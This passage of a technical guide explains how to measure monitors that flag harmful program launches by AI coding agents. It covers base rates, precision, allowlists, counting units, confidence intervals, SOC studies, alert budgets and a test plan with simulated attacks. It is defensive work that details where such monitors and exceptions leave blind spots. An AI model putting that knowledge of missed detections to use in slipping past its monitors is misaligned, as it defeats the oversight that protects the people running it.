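Recall is one minus the false negative rate. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. An analyst who complains of "99% false positives" usually means that only 1% of alerts are real, which is a precision of 1%. A false positive rate of 99% would mean that the monitor flagged 99% of harmless launches.

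Precision follows from the other two measures and the base rate. Suppose there are N launches and the base rate is b. Then b × N launches are harmful, and the monitor flags a share r of them, where r is the recall. The remaining (1 − b) × N are harmless, and the monitor flags a share f of those, where f is the false positive rate. Dividing the harmful launches flagged by all launches flagged removes N:

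```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

In a constructed example, Dana's company records a million launches in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83%, the month looks like this:

```
harmful launches flagged     0.83 × 100         =    83
harmless launches flagged    0.004 × 999,900    ≈ 4,000
precision                    83 / 4,083         ≈    2%
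```

The monitor correctly classifies 99.6% of harmless launches, but about 49 of every 50 alerts are still false. Catching every attack would raise precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, from about 2% to only 2.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two daily intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the false positive rate were one in 100,000, a detector with perfect recall would have a precision of 66%, and one with 70% recall would have a precision of 58%. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance, and that a team should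 compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions it expects.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, and the one for Dana's company is too. Precision would be 0.2% if ten of the million launches were harmful, and 17% if 1,000 were. A team that doesn't know its base rate should calculate precision with several values before trusting a promised figure.

It should also ignore claims about how safe the unflagged launches are. In Dana's company, 99.998% of them would be harmless, but the figure would be 99.99% even if the monitor flagged nothing.

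### What an allowlist saves and costs

Now suppose the company adds an allowlist that covers 95% of harmless launches and 30% of harmful ones, and the monitor checks only the rest. It then checks 49,995 harmless launches, which produce about 200 false alarms, and 70 harmful ones, of which it catches 58. With about 3,800 fewer false alarms and 25 fewer detections, precision rises from 2% to about 22% and recall falls from 83% to 58%.

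A narrower allowlist might cover 90% of harmless launches and only 5% of harmful ones:

| Allowlist | False alarms | Harmful launches caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 83 | 2% | 83% |
| Narrow (90% of harmless, 5% of harmful) | 400 | 79 | 16% | 79% |
| Wide (95% of harmless, 30% of harmful) | 200 | 58 | 22% | 58% |

The narrow list removes 3,600 false alarms but loses four detections. Widening it removes another 200 false alarms and loses 21 more detections, or roughly one missed attack for every ten false alarms removed. The wide list has the best precision in the table, so a team that tuned for precision alone would choose it.

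These figures assume that the monitor's error rates are the same for listed and unlisted launches, which is unlikely. Teams tend to list the commands they see most often, and a well-tuned monitor may already raise few false alarms on those. If half of the 4,000 false alarms come from the 5% of harmless launches that the wide list doesn't cover, the list leaves 2,000 false alarms, with precision at only 3% and recall still at 58%.

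The wide list would lower recall from 83% to between 53% and 70%. Without a list, the monitor catches 83 harmful launches and misses 17. If it would have caught all 30 harmful launches that the wide list covers, recall falls to 53%. If those 30 include all 17 that it would have missed anyway, only 13 detections are lost and recall is 70%. The number of false alarms left is less certain. It could be anything from zero to 4,000, so before writing the rule, the team should count how many of last month's false alarms each proposed entry would have removed.

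### Launches, commands, sessions and machines

The estimate of 4,000 false alarms also depends on applying the 0.4% rate to every launch. Auto mode's classifier judges what the agent asks to do, and in the session Sysdig recorded, each command led to about 13 launches. At that ratio, a million launches come from about 77,000 commands, and a 0.4% rate produces about 300 false alarms. If each harmful launch belongs to a different command and recall stays at 83%, precision is about 21%. The classifier is the same in both calculations, so a team comparing two products has to check what each vendor counted.

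Larger units move the numbers the other way. Suppose the million launches come from 10,000 sessions of 100 launches each, on 500 machines. The harmful ones occur in 20 sessions, five in each, and those sessions are on ten machines. If every error is independent, the chance that a clean session produces no false alarm is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%. The same month then gives these results:

| Unit | Total | Harmful | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
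|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.4% | 83% | 2% |
| Session | 10,000 | 20 | 33% | Nearly 100% | 0.6% |
| Machine | 500 | 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 2% |

Recall looks excellent when measured per session because a single alert across five launches counts as a detection. If preventing the harm requires blocking all five, the monitor succeeds only 39% of the time.

In practice, errors aren't independent. One odd build can cause dozens of false alarms in a single session, so fewer than a third of clean sessions would have a false alarm. A monitor that misses the first step of an attack may also miss the next four for the same reason. If the team investigates whole sessions, it should therefore measure error rates for whole sessions directly.

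For a CI job, the useful unit for counting false alarms is whatever an alert stops, such as a single launch or the whole job. If one alert ends the job and a clean job launches 200 programs, a false positive rate of 0.4% per launch would end 55% of clean jobs.

Attack alerts also come in groups. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a compromised database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The attack produced about 1,100 alerts, and 1,069 of them were of one kind. Counting by alert would credit that rule with more than a thousand successes for detecting one intrusion. Sophos counted machines for a similar reason.

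### What 52 examples can show

Error rates from small tests are uncertain. The 17% for auto mode comes from 52 actions, which implies about nine misses. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z is 1.96, its limits are:

```
( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In Dana's company, the monitor might therefore catch from 70 to 91 of the 100 harmful launches. Precision would hardly change across that range, but the company could miss as few as nine attacks a month or as many as 30.

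The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 calls, so its interval is much narrower, about 0.3% to 0.5%. That still means about 2,900 to 5,400 false alarms per million launches. The interval may also be too narrow, because calls from the same employee or session resemble each other and carry less information than 10,000 unrelated ones.

A rule that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. After n independent cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To show that a rule misses fewer than 5% of some kind of attack, a team needs about 60 different simulations without a miss. To show that its false positive rate is below one in 100,000, the level Axelsson wanted, the team needs about 300,000 harmless launches without a false alarm. The second test is often easier because harmless launches are simple to collect.

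An interval accounts only for random variation in sampling one kind of case. AmPermBench found an 81% miss rate for auto mode, far outside the 9% to 30% range, mainly because its tasks were chosen to be hard. More examples of the original kind would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to 81%.

### What studies of security teams found

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. Researchers have long asked how much of this work is wasted, and the answers depend a good deal on how people define a false positive.

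Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed SOC staff for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019) and found that managers and analysts disagreed about how their own operation worked. The interviewees didn't consider false positives a serious problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic followed this up in *99% False Positives* (2022), surveying 20 practitioners and interviewing 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed.

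In the interviews, analysts attributed most of these alerts to *benign triggers*, where the rule correctly matches the activity it describes but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, an agent might open saved browser passwords so that it can use a website. Improving the rule's pattern won't remove such alerts, because the pattern is already right and the analyst lacks the reason for the activity. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, so their sample may not be typical.

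The SOC in Yang and colleagues' study had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, about 115 million in all. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from failed attacks. On the same data, a team would therefore report a precision of at least 27% if it counted failed attacks as real alerts, but 0.01% if it counted only successful ones.

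Although there were many network alerts, they could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. Yang and colleagues warn that their centre is unusually open to outside users and that the results may not apply to endpoint monitors.

More recently, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded endpoint activity on 44 production servers for a week, during which they simulated an attack (*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*). Six Falco rules produced 15,060 alerts, of which 1,866 belonged to the attack. The other 13,194 were false alarms, about 1,900 a day.

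Across the eight datasets that Uetz and colleagues used, the share of alerts caused by an attack ranged from 0.5% (44 of 9,186) to 98% (13,612 of 13,861). Most of these datasets came from test networks, where the experimenters decide how much ordinary activity to simulate and for how long. Precision measured on a test network is therefore a poor predictor of precision at a company, but recall and the false positive rate transfer better if the activity is similar.

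### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts a team can investigate properly in the time it has. According to *SherAgent* (2026), a study of automated attack investigation, analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Suppose Dana's company has two analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts, 20 days a month. At 15 minutes an alert, they can handle 960 alerts a month.

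| Allowlist | Alerts in a month | Hours needed | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,083 | 1,021 | 240 |
| Narrow | 479 | 120 | 240 |
| Wide | 258 | 65 | 240 |

Without an allowlist, the analysts reach less than a quarter of the alerts. If they pick alerts at random, they see about 20 of the 83 harmful launches that the monitor caught, so the recall of the whole process is 20%. Either allowlist does much better, but the narrow one fits the budget even at 20 minutes an alert, so the team has no reason to use the wide one, which misses 21 more attacks.

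*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes tracking the *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on, and setting a tolerance for it at each site. In this example, the rate would be 76% without an allowlist. The rate is a useful warning sign because a team can measure it daily without knowing which alerts were true.

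The budget should leave some time unused, because a real incident takes analysts away from the queue. At Yang and colleagues' centre, the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average. Analysts also tire of false alarms before they run out of time to check them. Axelsson found no evidence on this from intrusion detection, but studies of plant control rooms suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its signals are false. Both allowlists produce a much higher share of false alarms than that.

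Analysts make mistakes on the alerts they do read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their decisions. If analysts recognised true alarms at the same rate, they would recognise about 65 of the 79 malicious launches caught with the narrow allowlist. The study is small, and analysts may not be equally good at judging true and false alarms.

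If there are still too many alerts to review, the team can rank them and work down the list until time runs out. Uetz and colleagues tested five ranking signals and measured how often each would place a random attack alert above a random false one. Random ranking would score 0.50. The rule's severity level scored 0.72 on average, and the number of different rules that fired on the same machine within about an hour scored 0.87. A weighted mix of all five signals scored 0.92 on datasets that hadn't been used to set the weights.

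In the dataset with 44 attack alerts among 9,186, the mix put 43 of the 44 in the top 10%, while ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. An analyst reading the mix's top 10% would still find about 20 false alarms for every attack alert.

Rarity did no better than chance across the eight datasets, which is more evidence that unusual launches aren't necessarily harmful. The best signal was alerts from several different rules on one machine, which resembles Elastic's requirement for two different detections beneath the same agent. This signal may work less well with coding agents, because one harmless session can involve a compiler, a download and a credential file. The datasets modelled office users, administrators and servers. Ranking also takes time, because the best version waits for later alerts. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average score fell from 0.92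 to 0.75.

### A test plan

Before testing a detection rule, the team should write down the unit it will count, what counts as harmful and how it will treat benign triggers. Otherwise it is tempting to settle doubtful cases in the rule's favour after seeing the results.

To measure false alarms, the team runs the rules over several weeks of recorded harmless launches, including at least one release, and counts the alerts. It should write exceptions using the earlier weeks and measure false alarms on the later ones, because an exception will always look good on the records used to write it. The records also need to come from people who use agents in different ways. Axelsson calls the choice of background activity crucial. He suspected that false alarm rates in an evaluation of detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, had stayed low because the harmless traffic never changed.

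Replay is less reliable for a classifier that blocks commands. A live agent would have done something else after the first block, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The team can count only the first block in each session and run some tasks live.

**Simulate harmful behaviour safely.** On a disposable machine, a script can read a fake key and send it to a server the team owns, or delete files in a copy of a project. Each simulation should have a harmless twin, as in the tests of CAPER. If the monitor misses one, the team should find out which stage failed:

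| What the records show | Repair |
|---|---|
| No event for the action | Extend the recording |
| An event, but no rule matched | Write or widen a detection rule |
| A match that an exception suppressed | Narrow the exception |
| An alert that nobody opened | Raise its priority or reduce the noise around it |
| An alert that an analyst dismissed | Add the missing context to the alert |

The person who writes the rules shouldn't see all the simulations in advance, because detection rates in the DARPA evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Sixty slight variations on one script also provide much less evidence than 60 different simulations, even if the formula gives the same interval for both.

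Measuring the last two rows of the table requires real analysts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that injects synthetic attacks into a SOC's alerts and scores the analysts' reports. Its experiment compares a noisy configuration with a quieter one and keeps the attack alerts the same in both, so any difference in the reports comes from the noise. A team doing this on a live system should tell whoever is responsible for isolating machines about the test.

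**Sampling unflagged launches** is the only step that checks for misses in real work, but a simple random sample finds very few. In the month with no allowlist, the monitor missed 17 harmful launches among nearly a million unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged launches at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 17.

Sampling each allow rule and exception separately, with more launches from the broad ones, works better. Fifty launches per rule are enough to show whether the rule still matches only the work its owner described, but not to measure the miss rate. To estimate a total from uneven samples, the team has to scale each group's results up to the group's real size, so a single finding can change the estimate a lot. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) used this method in *The Exclusion Ratchet* to check an automated test for changes that narrow a detection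 rule. They labelled only 15 of the 5,861 changes in one group, so each error in that sample represented about 390 in the whole group.

A second person should check each launch that a reviewer marks as harmful. If a reviewer mislabels even 1% of harmless launches, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms, and it probably contains no real attacks.

**Retest after each exception.** The team runs the same recordings and simulations before and after the change. Because the cases are identical, it can see exactly which detections the exception removed, even with a small set. For the compiler alerts from Dana's install, an invented result might look like this:

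| Exception | False alarms in the replay | Simulations caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 51 |
| Everything beneath pip | 20 | 38 |
| Only gcc beneath pip, in the project folder | 45 | 51 |

The broader exception prevents 25 more false alarms but misses 13 simulated attacks. The team should record these numbers with the exception's owner and reason, and always test all exceptions together, because ten exceptions that each hide 2% of harmful launches can together hide up to 20%.

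Retesting also needs to be scheduled, because nothing else is likely to prompt it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years, and three quarters of those removed were removed within their first year. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one for its attack technique, so contributors don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest exceptions first.

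Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing. SigmaHQ serves many organisations, and a company that tunes rules for its own machines may remove more of its exceptions. The counts also come from the automated test, and in a hand-labelled sample, 83% of the changes it identified were real (95% interval 71% to 90%).
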